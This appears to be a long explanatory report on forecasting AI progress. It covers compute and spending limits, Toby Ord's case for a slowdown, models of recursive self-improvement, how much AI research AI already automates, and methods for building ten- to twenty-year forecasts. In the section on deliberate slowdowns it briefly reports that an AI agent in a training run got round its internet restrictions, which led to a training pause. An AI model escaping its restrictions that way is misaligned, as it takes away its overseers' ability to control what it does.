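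To test part of this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models trained with ten times the compute had task time horizons about 2.8 times as long. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, with some levelling off at the top. They don't consider two families decisive evidence.

They then used OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI reaches a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens in the slow period. For example, if growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 comes one year late and one due in 2034 comes six years late. When they allowed for the levelling off, the delay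 for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

The model's calendar dates are already outdated because they start from a seven-month doubling time, and recent estimates are near four months. The faster doubling is also a problem for the model itself, because Epoch AI's data show no matching acceleration in compute. Something else must have lengthened task time horizons, probably the new post-training methods. The model is more useful for judging how a slowdown would spread than for predicting when it would happen.

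*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a forum post, points out that if investment stayed flat as a share of the economy, yearly gains of 3-fold from algorithms and 1.4-fold from hardware would still multiply effective compute by ten every 1.6 years, or 1.7-million-fold over a decade. But if algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, algorithms can't keep improving 3-fold a year while compute grows only 1.4-fold. With *λ*/*β* at 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues quote, effective compute would grow only about 700-fold over the decade.

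The same estimate gives researchers' own work about two-thirds of the weight in producing new algorithms. When Whitfill and colleagues included this work and let staff numbers keep growing, halving compute growth lowered the growth of the task time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. They exclude the possibility that AI systems doing research speed up progress without more compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that a shortage of compute probably would not prevent such a speed-up.

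Epoch AI noted in 2025 that developers could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two by moving compute from other uses. Since most of OpenAI's research compute goes to experiments, this would sustain the training trend while slowing the search for better methods.

### Toby Ord's case for slowing from 2027

Ord thinks that developers are also getting less for each increase in compute. Under the scaling laws, loss falls only as compute to the power of about −0.05, so halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that developers had managed this once and might manage it once more.

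Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), compared the returns to reinforcement learning and to longer reasoning, using charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models. Giving a model 100 times as much computation at run time typically raised its score on a hard test from about 20% to 80%. The same rise took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He estimates that an improvement equal to one GPT generation, which once took 100 times as much pre-training, would take a million times as much reinforcement learning.

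Reinforcement learning was cheap at first because developers used so little of it. If it costs 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5 (from 1 + 1 to 1 + 10). Ord thinks Grok 4 had reached this point by mid-2025 and that other developers were not far behind. Run-time computation can still grow, but customers or the company must pay for it each time someone uses the model.

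In a February 2026 forum discussion, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He expects compute scaling to matter roughly half as much to progress as it has since 2020. He also allows that new ways of using compute could arrive as old ones run out, as happened repeatedly under Moore's law, so that a series of S-curves adds up to a steady trend.

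Ord's figures for reinforcement learning rest largely on one company's mathematics scores, taken from charts with the numbers removed from the compute axis. They also describe the methods of 2024 and 2025, which developers have strong reasons to improve. His forecast will also be hard to grade, because strong benchmark results in 2027 would not clearly prove him wrong. He thinks METR's results might keep rising because the tests take little account of cost, and that benchmarks now overstate progress on other work.

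### Have people predicted these limits before?

In 2022 Lohn and Musser warned, in a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that compute growth was unsustainable. They expected researchers to turn away from "brute-force" methods and thought efficiency gains were unlikely to make up fully for the slowdown. But Grok 4, released in 2025, used about 200 times as much training compute as PaLM, the record holder in April 2022, so compute grew about fivefold a year. Their argument that budgets would limit growth was sound in the long run, but a forecast for 2025 based on it would have been badly wrong.

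In September 2025 Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, concluded that compute, investment, data and power could all stay on trend until 2030. This is compatible with the argument about lead times, published the same month, because the report is mainly about what is feasible and the argument is about what cautious investors will choose.

Revenue has grown too. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud business grew 39% and Microsoft's Azure 48%. Epoch AI also finds demand for AI output growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. New spenders keep arriving, such as SpaceX, which plans to invest $278 billion in its Colossus data centres in 2027, up from $88.1 billion in 2026. But cloud revenue growing at 40–50% can't support capital spending growing at 80% for very long. OpenAI has published a chart showing its compute and revenue both tripling each year,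 and presents this as a cycle in which compute produces revenue. Ord suspects that the cause runs mostly the other way, with revenue determining how much compute the company can buy. If so, compute growth will slow when customers stop increasing what they pay.

Efficiency can make up for part of the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the underlying compute grew 2.6-fold, so the rest of the growth came from chips and software better suited to this work. These replies seem strong enough that a forecast of three to five years shouldn't assume a sharp slowdown. They are much weaker for a twenty-year forecast, because none of them changes the spending ceilings in the table.

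### Slowing down on purpose

Developers or governments may also decide to slow down before they reach any limit. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that in September the company paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions. By November Epoch AI was testing a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

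In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators in AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

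A lower growth rate changes a long forecast much more than a pause does. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a two-week pause leaves it about 6% lower than it would have been, and a one-year pause leaves it at a fifth of that level, however far ahead one looks. Halving the yearly growth factor from 5 to 2.5 leaves it about 1,000 times lower after ten years. A pause may reduce compute by even less than calculated here, because chip factories keep working and developers can use the extra chips when they resume. Limits on building data centres or chip factories would have a longer-lasting effect.

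Past data are little help in predicting whether any of this will happen. A few people decided on the pauses of 2026, after particular incidents, and each company's choice also depends on what it expects its rivals to do. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and seven months later its chief executive was asking the whole industry to coordinate its pace. No trend line fitted in February would have predicted that request. Extrapolating from past compute growth implicitly assumes that the probability of a deliberate slowdown is close to zero. A forecaster can instead estimate that probability and work out the consequences of a slowdown separately.

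## Could AI research done by AI make the next decade faster?

AI companies increasingly use their own systems to build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. If better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI, progress could accelerate even while spending and chip supply grow more slowly. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

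Tom Davidson, now at Forethought, gives a modern version of this argument in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. He thinks fewer than a hundred people may now be driving the biggest innovations in AI. If a company built AI that does research as well as a top human scientist, it could run thousands or millions of copies, and each generation could then help design the next.

Researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement, but they define the term differently. METR (2026) notes that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for research that no longer needs people. Two people can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun and still expect the same progress.

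### How much depends on the strength of the feedback

A simple model shows why the feedback matters so much over a decade. Let *A* be the level of AI technology, for instance its algorithmic efficiency:

d*A*/d*t* = *gA*^(1+*b*)

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate at the start, when *A* = 1. The parameter *b* is positive if each advance makes the next one easier and negative if harder. When *b* is zero, growth is exponential.

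Two effects push *b* in opposite directions. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *C*. Doubling efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so research labour is *C* × *A*. If *λ* measures how much extra researchers help and *β* how quickly ideas get harder to find, then

d*A*/d*t* ∝ (*CA*)^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*) = *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

Here *b* equals *λ* − *β*, and the feedback speeds up growth only if the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty.

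For any *b* other than zero, the solution is *A* = (1 − *bgt*)^(−1/*b*). With *g* = 0.5, it gives:

| *b* | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | *A* becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.61 | 7.6 | 32 | never |
| 0 | 1.65 | 12 | 148 | never |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 18 | 1,024 | after 20 years |
| 0.2 | 1.69 | 32 | no bound | after 10 years |

After one year the highest value is only 5% above the lowest. No existing measure of AI could tell them apart, since METR's interval for a single model can run from half the estimate to double it. Someone who extrapolates smoothly from recent data in effect assumes that *b* is zero, and the data can't show whether that is right.

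The uncertainty is also lopsided. Lowering *b* from 0 to −0.2 divides the ten-year result by about five, but raising it to 0.1 multiplies the result by seven, and raising it to 0.2 removes the limit. A forecaster who gives *b* = 0.2 even a small probability gets an infinite average for *A*, so a median and an interval are much more useful than an average.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. Above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. AI development could cross that threshold before anyone saw progress speed up, and progress could be fast for other reasons while the number was below 1.

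AI can speed up progress over the decade without causing an explosion. A one-time doubling of research speed raises *g* from 0.5 to 1 and leaves *b* unchanged. With *b* at zero, *A* then reaches about 22,000 after ten years instead of 148. Even with *b* at −0.2, it reaches 243 instead of 32.

### Why nothing grows without bound

The infinite value in the table comes partly from assuming that feedback is instantaneous. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy a system before it can help build its successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that growth cannot become infinite unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

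If each advance in the example feeds back only once a year, the case with *b* = 0.2 reaches about 370 after ten years, compared with 58 when *b* is zero. Shorter cycles give larger numbers, but the result is finite for any fixed cycle length, even though growth can still be faster than exponential.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how the cycles might shrink. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on, they can make the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years. But training a large model takes weeks or months, and chipmakers need time to manufacture a new generation of chips, so the cycles would stop shrinking long before that.

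Some improvements also have ceilings. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of low-level code that runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so its efficiency can at most double. They also consider a training method with two parts, where AI can reduce the compute needed for only one of them. If each part uses half the total compute, reducing one part's share to almost nothing can at most double overall efficiency. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow until AI could improve the other part too. They think such growth spurts are likely, because AI will probably be better at some parts of model training than at others.

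A forecaster should therefore assume that a positive *b* holds for a few years, not a whole decade. How far *A* climbs before the spurt ends matters more than the date when *A* becomes infinite in the equation.

### How much of the research does AI do?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the ratings may have the same weaknesses as the models being rated. Despite the rise, the company found no sustained doubling of its research speed. A month later, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, but the range was so wide that the two findings may not conflict.

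Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every human working day, and the median user's agents cost more than $600 a day at public prices. Researchers asked their colleagues for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding help sessions because few people came.

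These figures measure activity, and the company expects overall progress to grow more slowly than activity. People had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had far more compute than in 2025.

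Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how the slowest step limits the benefit. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

When AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the whole job takes a little over a quarter of the time. Even if that 80% took no time at all, the job would take a fifth of the time, because the other 20% would take as long as before. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

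### Can agents do open-ended research?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so the agents could not find the answers online. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus graphics chips for its experiments. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

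They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had proposed hypotheses much like those the researchers had started with, but they abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human graders later raised, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

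The engineering went much better. The agents repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, and they needed people to fix only one software bug. Before the test, nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had done the work and had already answered the questions in their own way. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so the problem was probably not specific to Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues also suggest that developers could use AI reviewers to train better research agents, provided the reviewers can recognise good work. The test couldn't show whether they can, because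 both papers were bad.

Agents seem stronger when there is a score to improve, but even then their results are mixed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. Kirgis and colleagues cite another team whose agents beat the human baseline on the same task with a large automated search.

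*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, its results will look impressive only at first.

### Does the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. Their condition has the same meaning as a positive *b* in the model above. It requires the product of these three quantities to exceed 1:

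| Link in the loop | Their estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% growth in research effort | 1% |
| Growth in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | unknown |
| ECI points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) | 6.5 |

The first estimate is 1% because both efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

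Cunningham and colleagues think the real gain has been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. This is probably an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to only about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09).

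The conclusion depends heavily on the first estimate. The figure of threefold growth in efficiency comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which leaves out post-training. An Epoch AI researcher has suggested a tenfold rate, which would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. But METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold, or about 2 to 4% per point over 16 points. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research compute running coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort has probably grown faster lately, which would raise the threshold again.

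An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity had risen from twofold to fourfold over the last four points alone, each of those points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold, but the average would still be 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising. Two of them, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calibration is reasonable evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself on average up to mid-2026, but it doesn't justify fixing *b* below zero for the next ten years.

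### Coding speed and breakthroughs

Some of the people who expect a strong acceleration work at AI companies. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". That month more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, published a paper warning that the pace of AI development could become uncontrollable. They cited tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame. Clark had already put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

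These forecasters have better data than outsiders, but also reasons to believe in their companies' products. Still, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki has called for companies to slow down and for mandatory safety rules, and those calls are hard to explain as marketing.

Ramez Naam doubts that the feedback loop from AI doing AI research is as strong as others suggest. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published in September, he read OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as showing no acceleration, whatever the trend on benchmarks. OpenAI's figures support that reading at 80% reliability but not at 50%. For research, 50% reliability may be enough, because people can discard failures, if checking results takes much less time than producing them.

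Toby Ord objects that faster coding doesn't supply breakthroughs. AI research also involves choosing which experiments to run, noticing which conceptual problems matter and inventing new architectures, and he thinks current systems haven't shown they can do these things. He still finds an explosion credible but thinks it probably won't happen. The rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues are consistent with his view, since the agents did the engineering well but made poor judgements about the research.

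The history of algorithms partly supports Ord, because Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain from 2012 to 2023 to the transformer and only a 2.6-fold gain to small changes that helped at every scale. But if AI had produced such small changes ten times as fast, and they had kept their value, they would have compounded to a gain of about 14,000-fold over the same years (2.6¹⁰), more than the transformer and everything else combined. Ord's argument therefore depends on small improvements running out. That seems likely for any one design, given how much the known improvements overlap, but nobody has measured how soon it would happen.

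Anthropic has some evidence that judgement is improving too. Cunningham and colleagues report that the company compared its researchers' decisions with Claude's, and that Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. But choosing well within a project is much easier than inventing a new architecture. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows how much of AI development needs open-ended research and how much consists of improving a known score. If most of it consists of improving a known score, their agents' failures matter less than they seem to.

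Progress could also speed up in some areas and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that affect the economy. The loop in which AI improves AI needs only the narrow ones. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found a possible early sign of this split. Anthropic's own capability index showed Mythos making about six months' worth of progress in two months, while outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's index put it on the existing trend. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and agent tasks. A forecaster who measures AI by its programming skill could therefore expect a much faster decade than one who measures its effect on ordinary work.

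### Experiments need compute

Even a million excellent AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and nearly all the rest to experiments. If chips limit the number of experiments, extra researchers will spend most of their time waiting to run theirs.

How much this matters depends on how well research labour can replace compute. Economists often describe such a relationship with this formula, which here gives labour, *L*, and experimental compute, *E*, equal weight:

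research speed = (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*E*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Both inputs start at 1. The lower *ρ* is, the harder it is to replace one with the other, and at *ρ* = 0 the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *E*. If compute stays fixed, extra labour speeds up research as follows:

| *ρ* | Twice the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.33× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.5 | 1.37× | 3.8× | 4× |
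| −0.2 | 1.40× | 10× | 32× |
| 0 | 1.41× | 32× | no limit |

Doubling the labour has almost the same effect in every row. Past data are therefore little help in predicting what a thousandfold increase would do, because no company has had that much labour without more chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to use changes in relative prices to estimate how far labour can replace compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

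One reply is that better algorithms let experiments use less compute. If efficiency triples, the same chips can run three times as many experiments at a given level of performance. But experiments may have to grow along with the best models, because some methods are useful only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, if compute is fixed, capability reaches a ceiling however good the algorithms become.

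AI could also choose experiments better. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun told METR that most of their time went into ideas that didn't work, so a researcher with better judgement could learn more from the same chips. This argument depends on judgement, the ability that Kirgis and colleagues' agents most clearly lacked. Companies can also spend the revenue from better AI on more compute, but only as fast as investors and chipmakers allow.

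OpenAI's experience in August suggests that its researchers were already short of compute. New security rules cut the number of chips working on its Astra models by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly moved other work onto the freed chips, making up for about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting to run.

Cunningham and colleagues propose a direct test, in which a company randomly gives some teams more research labour and others more compute, then compares their progress. This would be expensive with human researchers but cheaper with AI agents. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Neither method would cover a thousandfold increase, where the rows of the table differ most, so a ten-year forecast would still have to allow for several values of *ρ*.

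## How should a ten- or twenty-year forecast be built and stated?

In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord gives a median forecast of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead. The table compares his forecast with others from 2026. The percentages in brackets are the chance of arrival by the date shown.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Early end | Median | Late end |
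|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, March | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2029 (10%) | 2038 | about 2126 (90%) |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord reported in March | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2027 (10%) | 2030 | after 2050 (90%) |
| Kokotajlo, August | AI that a leading company would keep rather than all its human software engineers | January 2027 (10%) | November 2027 | April 2030 (90%) |
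| Halstead, August | the same | January 2027 (10%) | January 2029 | January 2050 (90%) |
| Lifland, August | the same | June 2027 (10%) | January 2030 | October 2070 (90%) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at up to five times the cost | 2039 (25%) | 2050 | 2065 (75%) |

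The August forecasts come from Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. In November they gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Under Kokotajlo's March distribution, much the same milestone had only a 28% chance of arriving before January 2029.

The experts' dates apply only if AGI arrives this century. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the chance that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it did. Multiplying the two answers gives about a 20% chance by 2039, a 40% chance by 2050, and an overall median near 2057. These figures are approximate because different people gave the median answers.

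The AI Futures dates are instead conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Both conditions exclude some scenarios in which the milestone arrives late, so an unconditional forecast from either group would have a later median.

### Why the dates lean to the right

In every row, the late end is further from the median than the early end, usually much further. This is partly because an event can't happen before today but can be delayed almost indefinitely. Forecasters also usually calculate a date by dividing the remaining distance by a speed, which adds to the skew.

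A simple model from the August update shows this. It starts from coding uplift, the number of times faster that engineers write software with AI than without it. If the uplift is now *u*, the milestone requires *U*, and *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait is

wait = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 now, 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. The wait is 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months from August 2026. If uplift grows twice as fast, the milestone comes about 11 months earlier, but if it grows half as fast, it comes 21 months later. A twofold error in the growth rate therefore moves the date about twice as far if growth is slower than expected than if it is faster.

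Detailed scenarios tend to miss the effect of possible delays. A commenter in the discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* points out that repeatedly choosing the most likely next step gives too early a date when each step could run very late. Suppose that progress requires five steps, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three. Choosing the more likely duration for each step gives a forecast of five years. But there is only about an 8% chance that all five steps take one year each, and the most likely total is nine years.

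No single year describes such a distribution well. Lifland's August median was less than three and a half years away, yet he gave a 10% chance that the milestone would take more than 44 years. Ord thinks many apparent disagreements come from people describing different parts of similar distributions. For example, one person may say AI could transform the world within a few years and another that ten or twenty years is more likely, and both statements are true on Ord's own forecast. He also worries that when a widely quoted year passes without incident, the public will dismiss the forecasters, even if they had given that year a low probability.

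### Does disagreement call for a wider forecast?

Ord argues that everyone should have a broad distribution because well-informed people still disagree. Someone with a narrow forecast must think it very unlikely that those who disagree see things more clearly, but among equals the other person should see more clearly about half the time. He adds that many of the experts have broad distributions. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and Ord thinks combining their three forecasts is a reasonable approach.

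The effect of mixing is easy to calculate:

variance of the mixture = average variance of the forecasts + variance between their means

Suppose one forecaster's mean date for a milestone is 2032 and another's is 2048, each with a standard deviation of five years. Weighting their forecasts equally gives a combined standard deviation of 9.4 years. If the first forecaster gives the second only a 20% chance of being right, the combined figure is still 8.1 years, and at 5% it is 6.1. Disagreement can therefore widen a forecast considerably even when the forecaster thinks the critic is probably wrong, which makes Ord's argument stronger than it may first appear.

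But disagreement is not always a reason to widen a forecast. Two people may have different milestones in mind, or one may already have considered the other's evidence and found a mistake in it. Averaging can also make a forecast too cautious. If two people with independent evidence each think an event is 80% likely, someone with both sets of evidence should usually be more than 80% confident, but the average is still 80%. An averaged forecast can instead be too narrow, because it leaves out anything that none of the experts considered. The 2022 survey respondents were too confident as a group about their milestones, so for AI the greater danger is probably too narrow a forecast.

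Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and use the same model, but in August their median dates for coding automation were still more than two years apart. When a reader noted that their dates for more advanced AI weren't getting closer either, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. If collaborators using the same model can't agree, outsiders have little reason to adopt either date with confidence.

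### When a survey question misreports the experts

Using expert disagreement this way requires knowing what the experts think. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. It asked its panelists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for actual progress. The average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, and the institute at first reported these percentages as the chances of those scenarios.

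*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* makes two objections. The first is that the survey has no option for stagnation. Even its slow scenario includes AI that can do about half of all eight-hour freelance software jobs and robots that load dishwashers in some homes, so respondents may have treated this much progress as the least they should expect. The second is that a share of votes is not a probability, since a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

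One of the survey's authors replied that someone who expected stagnation could still choose the slow scenario as the closest match, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached it. This answers part of the first objection, but measuring the effect of the wording would require asking another group with a slowest scenario that involves less progress. The second objection is clearly right. An expert who is certain of moderate progress but expects the panel to split evenly would give the same answer as one who has no idea what will happen. The institute corrected its report in December 2025. Its question about AGI before 2100 avoids this problem by asking for a probability directly.

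Wording can have much larger effects. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

### Mixing slowdown, trend and acceleration

The limits on money and chips support a slowdown, the recent record supports a continued trend, and AI's growing part in AI research supports an acceleration. A forecaster doesn't have to choose between them. They can estimate the chance of a milestone in each scenario and weight the answers by how likely the scenarios are:

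*P* = *w*₁*P*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂ + *w*₃*P*₃

Here is an invented example:

| Scenario | Weight | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 40% | 15% | 35% |
| Continued trend | 40% | 45% | 75% |
| Acceleration | 20% | 85% | 90% |
| Mixture | 100% | 41% | 62% |

The ten-year chance is 0.4 × 15% + 0.4 × 45% + 0.2 × 85% = 41%. Moving ten points of weight from slowdown to acceleration raises it to 48%. Two people who disagree by ten points about whether AI will greatly speed up research therefore differ by only seven points about the milestone, and they can trace that difference to their disagreement about research speed.

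The weights should change even if the milestone doesn't arrive. The acceleration scenario had only a 15% chance of a wait longer than ten years, so if ten years pass without the milestone, its weight falls from 20% to about 5%, while the weight on slowdown rises from 40% to 58%. The chance of the milestone in the second decade is then about 36%.

Scenarios need definitions that cover the whole forecast period, because a fast year can come before a slow decade. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* compares three cases: METR's task time horizon doubles every 3.5 months, it doubles every 7 months as it did earlier, or it returns from the fast rate to the slow one. Over ten years, the fast rate multiplies the horizon by about 21 billion and the slow rate by about 145,000. One fast year followed by nine slow ones multiplies it by about 480,000, much closer to the slow result. A burst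 of progress next year would therefore be weak evidence about the decade unless it also made a longer acceleration more likely.

The same post reports that some people at AI companies have called their AGI dates bimodal, with two peaks. They attributed most progress to companies buying more chips, so AGI might arrive during the rapid build-up, but if it doesn't, slower growth in chip purchases could push it much later. A mixture of distributions can represent this, while a curve with a single peak around the median would put too much probability between the two peaks.

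Setting the weights is harder than combining the forecasts. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to four measures of capability and compares how well each curve predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. Testing curves on left-out data is a good way to weight forecasts for the next year or two, but it can't settle the weights for ten years, because the curves differ most in the period for which nobody has data.

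A forecast may still need a wide range when several methods agree. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in August because extrapolations of task time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue all gave him similar dates. In November, Lifland and colleagues tried a wider set of methods, and their median dates for AI that could replace a company's human researchers ran from February 2027 to mid-2028. But most of these methods draw on Anthropic's recent record, so an error in interpreting that record could move nearly all the dates together.

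A forecaster can allow for such errors by adding a scenario in which they have misunderstood the problem. Halstead did something similar in Lifland and colleagues' August update. He reduced the model's 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by 2035 to 80%. Giving a one-in-seven chance to a scenario in which the model is wrong and the milestone doesn't come before 2035 has almost the same effect, reducing the chances to 60% and 77%.

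In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. The early dates allow for AI speeding up its own development, and the later ones for technical obstacles or a shortage of compute. He includes dates after 2045 mostly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

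### Choosing the inputs

A forecaster can start by making a forecast from each of several reference classes before looking at the others. For AGI by the late 2030s, Davidson's prior from other ambitious research goals gave about 8% by 2036, while the expert panel's answers imply about 20% by 2039. Models based on recent progress give much higher numbers. The definitions differ, so the forecaster shouldn't simply average these figures. But someone who ends up at 70% should be able to say what they know about AI that makes the low starting points wrong.

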